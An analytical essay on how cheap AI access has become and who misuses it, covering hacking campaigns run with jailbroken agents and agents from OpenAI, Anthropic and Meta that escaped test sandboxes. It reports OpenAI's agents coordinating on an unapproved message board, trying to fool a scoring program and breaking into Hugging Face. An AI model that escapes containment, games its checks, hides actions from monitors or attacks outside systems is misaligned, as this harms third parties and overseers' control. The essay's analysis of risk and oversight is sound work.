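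The accusers have a commercial interest, the accused have an obvious reason to deny the claim, and both could be partly right. Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, which would be expected if its developer had copied the more common skills. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible cause, but a developer that concentrated on other skills would get the same result. The disagreement is about how much distillation contributed, and the method works for an individual with a thousand dollars whichever side is right.

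### The price of an answer

People who use a model through a provider pay by the token and don't need their own hardware. Open weights lower this price because any company with servers can offer the same model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains. In January 2025, Epoch AI described DeepSeek's R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. OpenAI had released the full o1 the month before.

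AISI's test shows how uneven such price falls can be. A run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or the better Opus 4.6. Four months later, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks and cost an estimated $46 for the same number of tokens, a little over half as much. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on those tasks and cost $1.19, so the price per token for that level of skill had fallen about 71-fold in five months.

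The price of finished work is what matters to the user, and a cheap model may need more tokens to do the same job. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. There V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 $12.50, a 45-fold difference. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 $15.17, so in this pair the open model's advantage was larger per task than per token. (These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models elsewhere, and its real costs may have differed.)

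By leaving out tasks that either model sometimes failed, AISI made the comparison fair but also favoured the cheap models. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *s*, the average cost per success is

*c / s*

for a user who can recognise a success and simply tries again after a failure. On this basis V4-Pro would be cheaper than a model that costs $12.50 and always succeeds, as long as it succeeded in more than one attempt in 45. Checking the results changes this a great deal. If somebody has to spend $5 worth of time on each attempt, V4-Pro has to succeed about 30% of the time to be the cheaper choice.

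Repeated attempts don't help if a task is beyond the model. On AISI's 32-step network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so no amount of spending on GLM-5.2 would complete the chain. Prices therefore collapse for routine tasks but fall much less for people who always want the hardest available work done. Interconnects describes the same division in the market, where costs fall sharply once an open model can do a task, but many users keep paying for the best closed model because it continues to make new tasks possible.

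### What it takes to run one

Running a model privately avoids the provider's monitoring, but then the hardware matters. All the parameters have to fit in memory, even in designs that use only a small share of them for each token:

*memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8*

Many users save memory by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, GLM-5.3's roughly 750 billion parameters need about 375 gigabytes of memory, plus room for the text it is processing. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes and rents for about $16 an hour at the price used above. Kimi K3 is about three times as large as GLM-5.3 and needs at least two such servers. RedMonk considers it impractical to run at home.

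Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B needs only about 14 gigabytes of memory when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, so it fits on a good consumer graphics card. But it scores only 20 on a widely used index of general ability, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer card match the frontier's performance within a year. If that still holds, someone with a gaming computer is a year or less behind the frontier, compared with a few months for someone who rents a server.

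### What $1,000 buys

The figures below compare what a fixed sum buys when spent on building, altering or using a model. They use AISI's task costs from July 2026 and chips at $2 an hour.

| Route | What $1,000 buys |
|---|---|
| Use Claude Opus 4.5 | about 80 of AISI's cyber tasks |
| Use DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 3,600 of the same tasks |
| Alter a small open-weight model | about 1,000 half-hour training runs on one chip |
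| Alter a 14-billion-parameter model by distillation | nearly two passes through 4 billion tokens, without the cost of the answers |
| Build a model like GPT-2 | 13 to 20 complete training runs |
| Build a model like V4-Pro | less than one 15,000th of the final training run |

The half-hour runs are like the ones that Anthropic's agents used to repair alignment failures. Harder tasks cost much more. In October, Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. That is still a small sum for an ability that the buyer could not have built with $10 million.

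### If the suppliers stopped

This spread of capability depends on companies that can afford to train the models and are willing to share them. Some have become less willing. Meta moved from its open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through a paid service, and Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to Kimi K3 than to K2. RedMonk finds that companies are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. But OpenAI returned to open weights in 2025, and Amazon has now released a leading model. Because future releases are uncertain, the Manhattan Institute wants American developers to commit to a regular release schedule in exchange for protection from antitrust law.

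Companies willing to release capable models may also lose the means to build them. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries, and that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases as a result. Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware forecasts that these measures together could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Raschka's more recent figure, three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a measurement. But his figures show how quickly a lag can grow. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because nobody had released a better open model.

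If every developer stopped publishing weights, existing copies would remain available, but newer capabilities would spread mainly through paid services and training from scratch. With costs falling by a combined 4.2× a year, someone with $10,000 would wait about five years to afford V4-Pro's final training run. Under the faster catch-up estimates in the previous section, the wait would be less than two years, but those rates depend partly on distillation.

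Cheaper computation, the cause Yudkowsky named, therefore explains only part of the access to AI that poorly funded actors have today. Much of that access comes from decisions by a small number of well-funded companies. Those companies could decide differently, but nearly all of them would have to, because a single release at a given level of capability makes that level available to everyone.

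## What actors with few resources have done with AI

People with little money have mostly used AI that richer companies built. Fewer are known to have altered a model, and the few who have built their own for a dangerous purpose have built narrow systems. Most of the documented harm comes from computer crime.

### Skill and labour

AI can supply skill that an attacker lacks, or do work that the attacker knows how to do but has no time for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) has an example of each. A criminal with only basic coding skills sold AI-generated ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In a separate case, an attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run a large extortion scheme. According to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, the scheme hit at least 17 organisations within a month,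 including healthcare providers and emergency services. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might once have taken a team. He was talking about sophisticated attackers, so the extortion case is mainly an example of AI saving labour.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026, and broke into at least 14 of 42 organizations. The stolen data included party donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some of them from minors. The attacker put this data and older leaks into a search engine on the dark web, where anyone could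 search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

This person paid almost nothing for computing because the campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, which are codes that let software use a paid AI service at the key owner's expense. Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into the equivalent of a professional group. That may be right, but the attacker also built a tool to find exposed keys and directed several agents at once, which suggests they already knew a fair amount about software.

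Two members of a Chinese-speaking group in Hunan province were undergraduates. The group targeted about fifty organisations and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its AI agents also searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The group's members may have been poor, but they weren't novices. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

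Experienced criminals benefited from AI too. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts, used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic says operators like these often don't understand the systems they break into and leave the details to the AI.

### Beginners with agents

The best examples of AI supplying skill come from press reports. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by having Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, do the technical work. He was still inexperienced, and his own work had some serious flaws.

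The attacker in a case from November 2026 seems to have had even less skill. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm SOCRadar. Over nine days, a French speaker attacked more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls using a jailbroken agent, one whose model's safeguards he had got around. He typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French, and the agent wrote the programs that carried them out. Researchers found his prompts and 10 gigabytes of stolen data on a server he had left open. He supervised the agent closely, giving it about 200 orders a day, but the case is important here because he could give those orders without knowing how to carry any of them out.

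Other reports from the autumn show how cheap such attacks have become, but are less clear about skill. A Chinese-speaking hacker reportedly used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50 each, according to IBTimes UK's *It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff* (2026). It isn't established that the hacker stole any data. In Sofia, police arrested a 19-year-old over AI-assisted attacks on state institutions, private companies and Bulgaria's public broadcasters. He is accused of taking the personal data of thousands of people to sell it, as BNT News reported in *ГДБОП задържа 19-годишен за кибератаки срещу БНТ, БНР и държавни институции*. (BNT is one of the broadcasters he allegedly attacked.)

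In what may be the most damaging of these cases, AI is said to have greatly expanded a Korean hacking operation that had already run for most of a year. Police arrested seven people who had allegedly hacked about 90 organisations, including hospitals and universities, and stolen 8.2 million records. The group threatened 38 of the victims and demanded a total of 360 million won, or about $7,000 each. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes the alleged ringleader as self-taught, but he had also worked in penetration testing, which means attacking systems with permission to find their weaknesses. The hacking began in September 2025, and he reportedly didn't use AI extensively until the following August.

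These cases can't simply be added up, because most of the attackers are unnamed and two reports may describe the same person. Careless attackers are also probably overrepresented, because people who leave their prompts on an open server are much easier to study.

Material made cheaply to cause harm may also fail to do so. One person in rural Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts to invent at least 1,500 headlines and 300 news stories supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. Matching videos appeared on several social media platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. It also found no such evidence for most of the influence operations it examined. The widest real audiences belonged to state media, which already had radio and television stations.

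### Does an attacker's skill still matter?

Anthropic says that the cases in its threat reports aren't typical misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

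Technical skill was only weakly correlated with risk. When the researchers removed skill from the total risk score, its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the rest. We would expect a weak correlation if models supplied much of the skill that attackers lack. But the score also counts how much the model helped, and experts may need less help than beginners, which would lower the correlation even if experts still did far more damage. Guru and colleagues also stress that the score isn't a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

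Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% developed tools with it, usually malware, while only 6.5% used it to spread from one machine to others inside a network. This smaller group had the highest average scores. In the second half of the year, more people of low and middling skill used Claude during live attacks. Better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. The sample includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic could describe in detail.

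### Comparison with a state-linked campaign

For comparison, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It had noticed the campaign that September and attributed it to a group it suspected was state-sponsored. The Hacker News reported in *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) that the group used Claude Code to attack about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that some of the intrusions succeeded.

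The lone hacktivist had at least as many victims as the state-linked group. But the group compromised government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries, which are presumably harder to break into than a political party's website.

Guru and colleagues gave this group the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques from a standard catalogue, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The group stood out for its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run tools and use the results to choose the next step without waiting for a person.

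Copying good scaffolding takes much less skill than writing it. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, and several used scaffolding that anyone can download. The hacktivist's campaign came about half a year after the state-linked one. That is similar to the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured between open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks, so methods seem to spread from rich actors to poor ones about as fast as the models do.

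Anthropic concludes that the main difference between states and small criminal groups is now what they want, not how sophisticated they are. Its evidence doesn't quite support this, because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, so they show what the most successful small attackers can do. The same report describes a Russian espionage group that compromised at least three suppliers of hotel Wi-Fi to single out guests connected with Ukraine. An operation like that still needs people who know whom to look for and what to do with the information. In all the cases, humans made the most important decisions, such as choosing targets.

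Small attackers also didn't have the best models. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the 2026 report involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

### Novices in a laboratory

These cases don't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, because they lack the comparison group that a randomised trial provides. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on dangerous biology.

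Researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

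On the main outcome, completing the three central tasks, 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't suggest that AI made anyone worse. Both rates were lower than expected, since Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that AI was useless either.

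The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval runs from a moderate hindrance to more than double the success rate. The results for partial progress were more consistent, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

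The models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

AI has helped beginners more with hacking than with biology, possibly because a hacking agent can carry out its own suggestions, check within seconds whether they worked and try something else. In a laboratory, a person has to do the work by hand, and a mistake may not show up for days. Computation is a weaker substitute for understanding when each attempt is slow and requires skills that a person has to learn.

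The trial is weaker evidence about the present. All the models date from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on some of these tasks. Participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants didn't have to combine the steps into a complete project. A novice working alone on an ordinary budget would have to obtain the equipment and materials and combine the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

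The people who got the most out of AI in biology already had training and institutional support. The five biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 report all involve working scientists rather than novices. Several were in state-supported programmes, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. One researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu with Claude. Anthropic's safeguards restricted this work to its weakest models, whose help the company judged to be mainly clerical. In another case, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour.

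### Altering a model

There is much less evidence about people who alter models. Developers can't monitor downloaded copies of open-weight models, so their threat reports don't cover them. In the cases above, attackers mostly changed the model's instructions or the software around it, rather than its parameters. The largest known attempts at distillation come from wealthy companies. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone.

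In Mali, a person whom Anthropic believes to be an independent consultant used a single Claude subscription to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. It uses locally hosted models outside Anthropic's control, so banning the consultant interrupted further development but didn't shut the platform down. The consultant did the work of a whole team of engineers, but didn't have to be rich or powerful because the client was a state.

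### Narrow models that small teams can build

A narrow model does one job, such as recognising objects in pictures or predicting a property of a molecule. The clearest case of a small team training one for a violent purpose comes from Russia. In May 2026, a few freelancers began using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. On a rented machine, they trained a vision model to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly", using footage of combat in Ukraine that they had collected online. They designed the system to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. They claimed to have state funding, but Anthropic couldn't verify this and doesn't think they were a state body.

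Narrow models are cheap to train because they need only examples of their own task, while a general model needs trillions of tokens of text on every subject. AlphaFold was cheap to train for this reason. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 million parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train on a billion tokens. One H100 chip can do that in half an hour, for about a dollar. By the same rule, DeepSeek's V3 needed more than five million times as much computation.

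The prediction that dangerous AI could be built with little money is correct for narrow models, but money was never the only obstacle. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that a small company's drug-discovery model could be turned to harmful ends. Chemists use such models to avoid toxic molecules, but the same predictions can be used to look for them. The company could do this on a small budget because its staff understood chemistry, so the example is better evidence that dangerous AI can be built with little money than that it can be built with little understanding. Anyone who wanted to use such a molecule would also still have to make it.

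Someone without that training may not need to build biological tools, because many are openly available (RAND reviewed such tools in 2025). AI can also help an expert build new ones. One of the scientists in Anthropic's report used Claude to develop a system for designing molecules based on animal venoms. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the system could also have produced harmful compounds.

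### No known dangerous general model

No poorly funded actor appears to have trained a dangerous general model from scratch. How much this proves depends on how likely such a project would have been to come to light. If *d* is the probability that somebody would have reported it, then after hearing of no such project one should adjust the odds that it exists as follows:

*new odds = old odds × (1 − d)*

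Silence cuts the odds to 10% of their earlier value if *d* is 90%, but only to 80% if *d* is 20%.

For a large model, *d* is probably high. The prices used earlier imply that the final training run of DeepSeek V4-Pro took about eight million chip-hours, or 4,000 chips running for almost three months. Renting that much hardware unnoticed would be hard, and a poor actor couldn't pay for it anyway. For a narrow model trained on a single machine, *d* is close to zero. The Russian freelancers were discovered because they used Claude to write their software, and a team that wrote its own code might never have been found.

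The lack of reports of poorly funded actors training their own models may also be due more to a lack of need than a lack of ability. Someone who can break into a company for $50 with an existing model has little reason to spend years learning to train one.

It is even weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's worry about well-meaning builders, because threat reports cover people who mean to do harm. A small, well-meaning team would break no rules by training a model, and its work would look like ordinary research until something went wrong.

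## Whether the best-funded developers were the careful ones

Readers who apply the claim about careless builders to small teams assume that the best-funded developers hire the best researchers and take the most care. Yudkowsky assumed part of this in 2001, when he expected the leading projects to have the brightest researchers.

In 2026, agents run by several of the richest developers got into other organisations' computers while the developers were training or testing them. Nobody had told the agents to do this, and in the largest case the developer took more than a week to realise what had happened.

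### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computer that was supposed to be isolated from the internet and from the other agents, but the agents got around both barriers. Hugging Face later recovered records of about 17,600 of their actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents were active inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, and the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with tests like ExploitGym.

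The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that OpenAI had never approved. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

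Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. They looked for a general way to fool the scoring program and divided the work among themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of the company's models, but that these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

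The attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer the scoring program required. They expected the program to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version didn't. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while Hugging Face's own investigators thought the agents were trying to get the solutions.

OpenAI blames the behaviour partly on training. When it reviewed old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. The training had then reinforced this. The company had optimised a score that did not capture what it wanted, which is the weakness of gradient training that makes alignment hard. More money did not help, because the extra computation went into optimising the same score.

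### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI had already seen parts of this. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an internal team noticed the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared service. The security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service. But the people in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and OpenAI resumed the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

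Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company connected the two events on 20 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test to find out what the models could do. That is a good reason not to block a model's attempts, but a monitor that only alerted a person would probably not have affected the measurement. OpenAI had the money and the technical means to notice the attack, but in this case it mainly lacked caution.

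*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* can't establish how careless OpenAI was. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company's offices and studied about 1,300 records of agents' work. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to its own infrastructure and its plans to fix the problems. It could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators weren't paid, but they accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their wording. One reader who commented on the forum version objected to the terms, not the investigators, and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport accident investigators have.

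On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of flaws and without proper oversight. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and speed above safety. These allegations have not been tested at trial. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

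### Incidents at other developers

Other companies had similar problems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations. The stated cause was different from OpenAI's. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a security specialist explains that in some of the summer's cases, configuration mistakes had left a route to the internet open while the models had been told they were in a simulation. Such a model may treat a real company as a practice target. By contrast, some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and went ahead. Configuration mistakes are easier to fix, but they are also a more ordinary kind of carelessness.

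Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, counts five cases in July and August in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta reached real organisations from a test environment. The count relies on company disclosures and includes no cases from Google. Google's agents may have stayed inside their test environments, or Google may not have noticed or reported a case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

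Security failures continued after the summer. On 20 September, another of OpenAI's research models got out of its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but the run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. OpenAI had strengthened its security by then, and a two-hour delay is much better than a week, but it shows that detecting a problem doesn't guarantee stopping it quickly.

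### How outsiders grade the developers

Incidents alone don't show how a company's usual precautions compare with its competitors'. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has tried to grade those precautions in its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta each received a D. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and DeepSeek both failed. None of the seven scored above a D on planning for the most extreme risks.

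The grades don't track wealth closely. Google and Meta had far larger profits than Anthropic, but both ranked below it. Meta and xAI are the clearest examples of developers that could afford better precautions and had not adopted them. But the two failing companies were also among the least wealthy on the list, which fits the idea that poorer developers take less care. Companies score higher on an index like this by publishing policies, so the grades partly measure openness. The grades also predate the incidents of 2026, when the companies with the best two grades both lost control of agents.

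### Pledges, pauses and a postponed model

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The developer with the best grade had made its caution depend on how far behind its rivals were, which is the clearest evidence that competition affects caution.

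OpenAI made its first major changes after the attack, when it delayed some of its training and locked away the parameters of the model chiefly responsible. In August it announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It again stopped training its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

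During those eleven days, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents succeeded by exploiting flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and OpenAI fixed what they had found. The testing was serious, but it also shows how much a well-funded developer had overlooked. In late October, METR and Redwood published further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

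OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, to gain more time to meet its safety criteria. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use on 17 November. The decision therefore cost the company some weeks of sales but did not end its ability to compete. A week later, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models had become harder to control as they became more capable. They were discussing whether to keep such models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company has committed to either step for the whole next generation.

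On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. Smaller research experiments continued during the delay.

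Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay, so it is better evidence of caution than a pause after an attack. But outsiders can't verify the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. It still argues that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

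The delay is also short given how fast the work is moving. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year at that pace would bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace.

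### Ten projects or a hundred

Amodei defends the length of the delay by saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 6% of a two-year lead. A developer's lead therefore limits how much care it can take without falling behind. A larger budget does not lengthen the lead if competitors' budgets grow as well, so a company with billions of dollars can still be short of time.

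Yudkowsky described this limit in 2001, when he considered a "controlled ascent" in which developers hold back an AI's self-improvement for safety. He wrote that the time this takes has to be small compared with the differences in speed between projects, so a project with a shorter lead has less time for it. He also thought that if many projects were roughly equal, awareness of the problem would have to spread through the whole field, because no single careful project could be relied on to finish first.

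His remark that humanity might manage with ten first-rank projects but not a hundred concerns the harsher case of supersaturated computing power, where a single project that skimps on safety can win. A simple calculation, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows why the number matters. If each of *n* projects has an independent probability *q* of skimping on safety, the chance that none of them does is

*(1 − q)^n*

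With *q* at 5%, that chance is 60% for ten projects and 0.6% for a hundred.

The frontier today has fewer than ten projects by most counts, and computing power is still scarce enough that developers compete for it. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, this should be the manageable case. But the calculation treats *q* as fixed, and close competition can raise it by pushing developers to hurry. If five projects each have a 30% chance of skimping, the chance that all of them are careful is only 17%, compared with 60% for ten projects at 5% each.

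Competition could also make developers more careful. Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Some copying has occurred. In November, OpenAI gave four outside evaluators, including METR, extensive access to its models and records, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributes this partly to political pressure.

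The critic thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to race for capability to have this influence, which encourages others to race too. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit as long as even the best current practice is inadequate. Whether he is right depends on how much slower the others would go without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

Amodei does not expect voluntary measures to be enough. He wants a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. It would also make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. Because the wait would apply to all of them, none would lose its lead to the others by being careful. But foreign developers would gain on them all, which is one reason Amodei rejects stopping altogether.

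### Why counting incidents can't settle it

Only developers with very capable models could have had the well-known incidents, so the fact that they all happened at large companies doesn't show that small teams would have been safer. The attack on Hugging Face required agents that could find unknown flaws in several systems and keep working for days, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at the time. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Small operators would then have to contain such agents too, usually without a security team.

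A rich developer's safety staff did not prevent the attack, but they helped uncover it. A small team has fewer people to watch its agents, though it can share information more easily than OpenAI did. In a team of five, the person who restarted the tests in July would probably have known about the messages a colleague noticed in May.

Large developers may also appear worse because they disclose more. OpenAI published a long technical report, let outsiders publish another, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. However, Hugging Face announced the break-in first, and California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of lost control but had publicly reported only 27. Even so, if a small team had caused these cases without noticing, nobody would have heard of most of them.

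The effect of scale and disclosure can be large. The number of known incidents is roughly

*known incidents = N × r × d*

where *N* is the number of runs, *r* is the chance that a run leads to an incident, and *d* is the chance that someone detects and reports it. Suppose a large company makes 50,000 runs with an incident in one of every 10,000, and reports 80% of them. It will have four known incidents. A small team that makes 200 runs, has an incident in one of every 100, and reports 10% of them can expect 0.2. The small team would be a hundred times as careless and look twenty times as safe.

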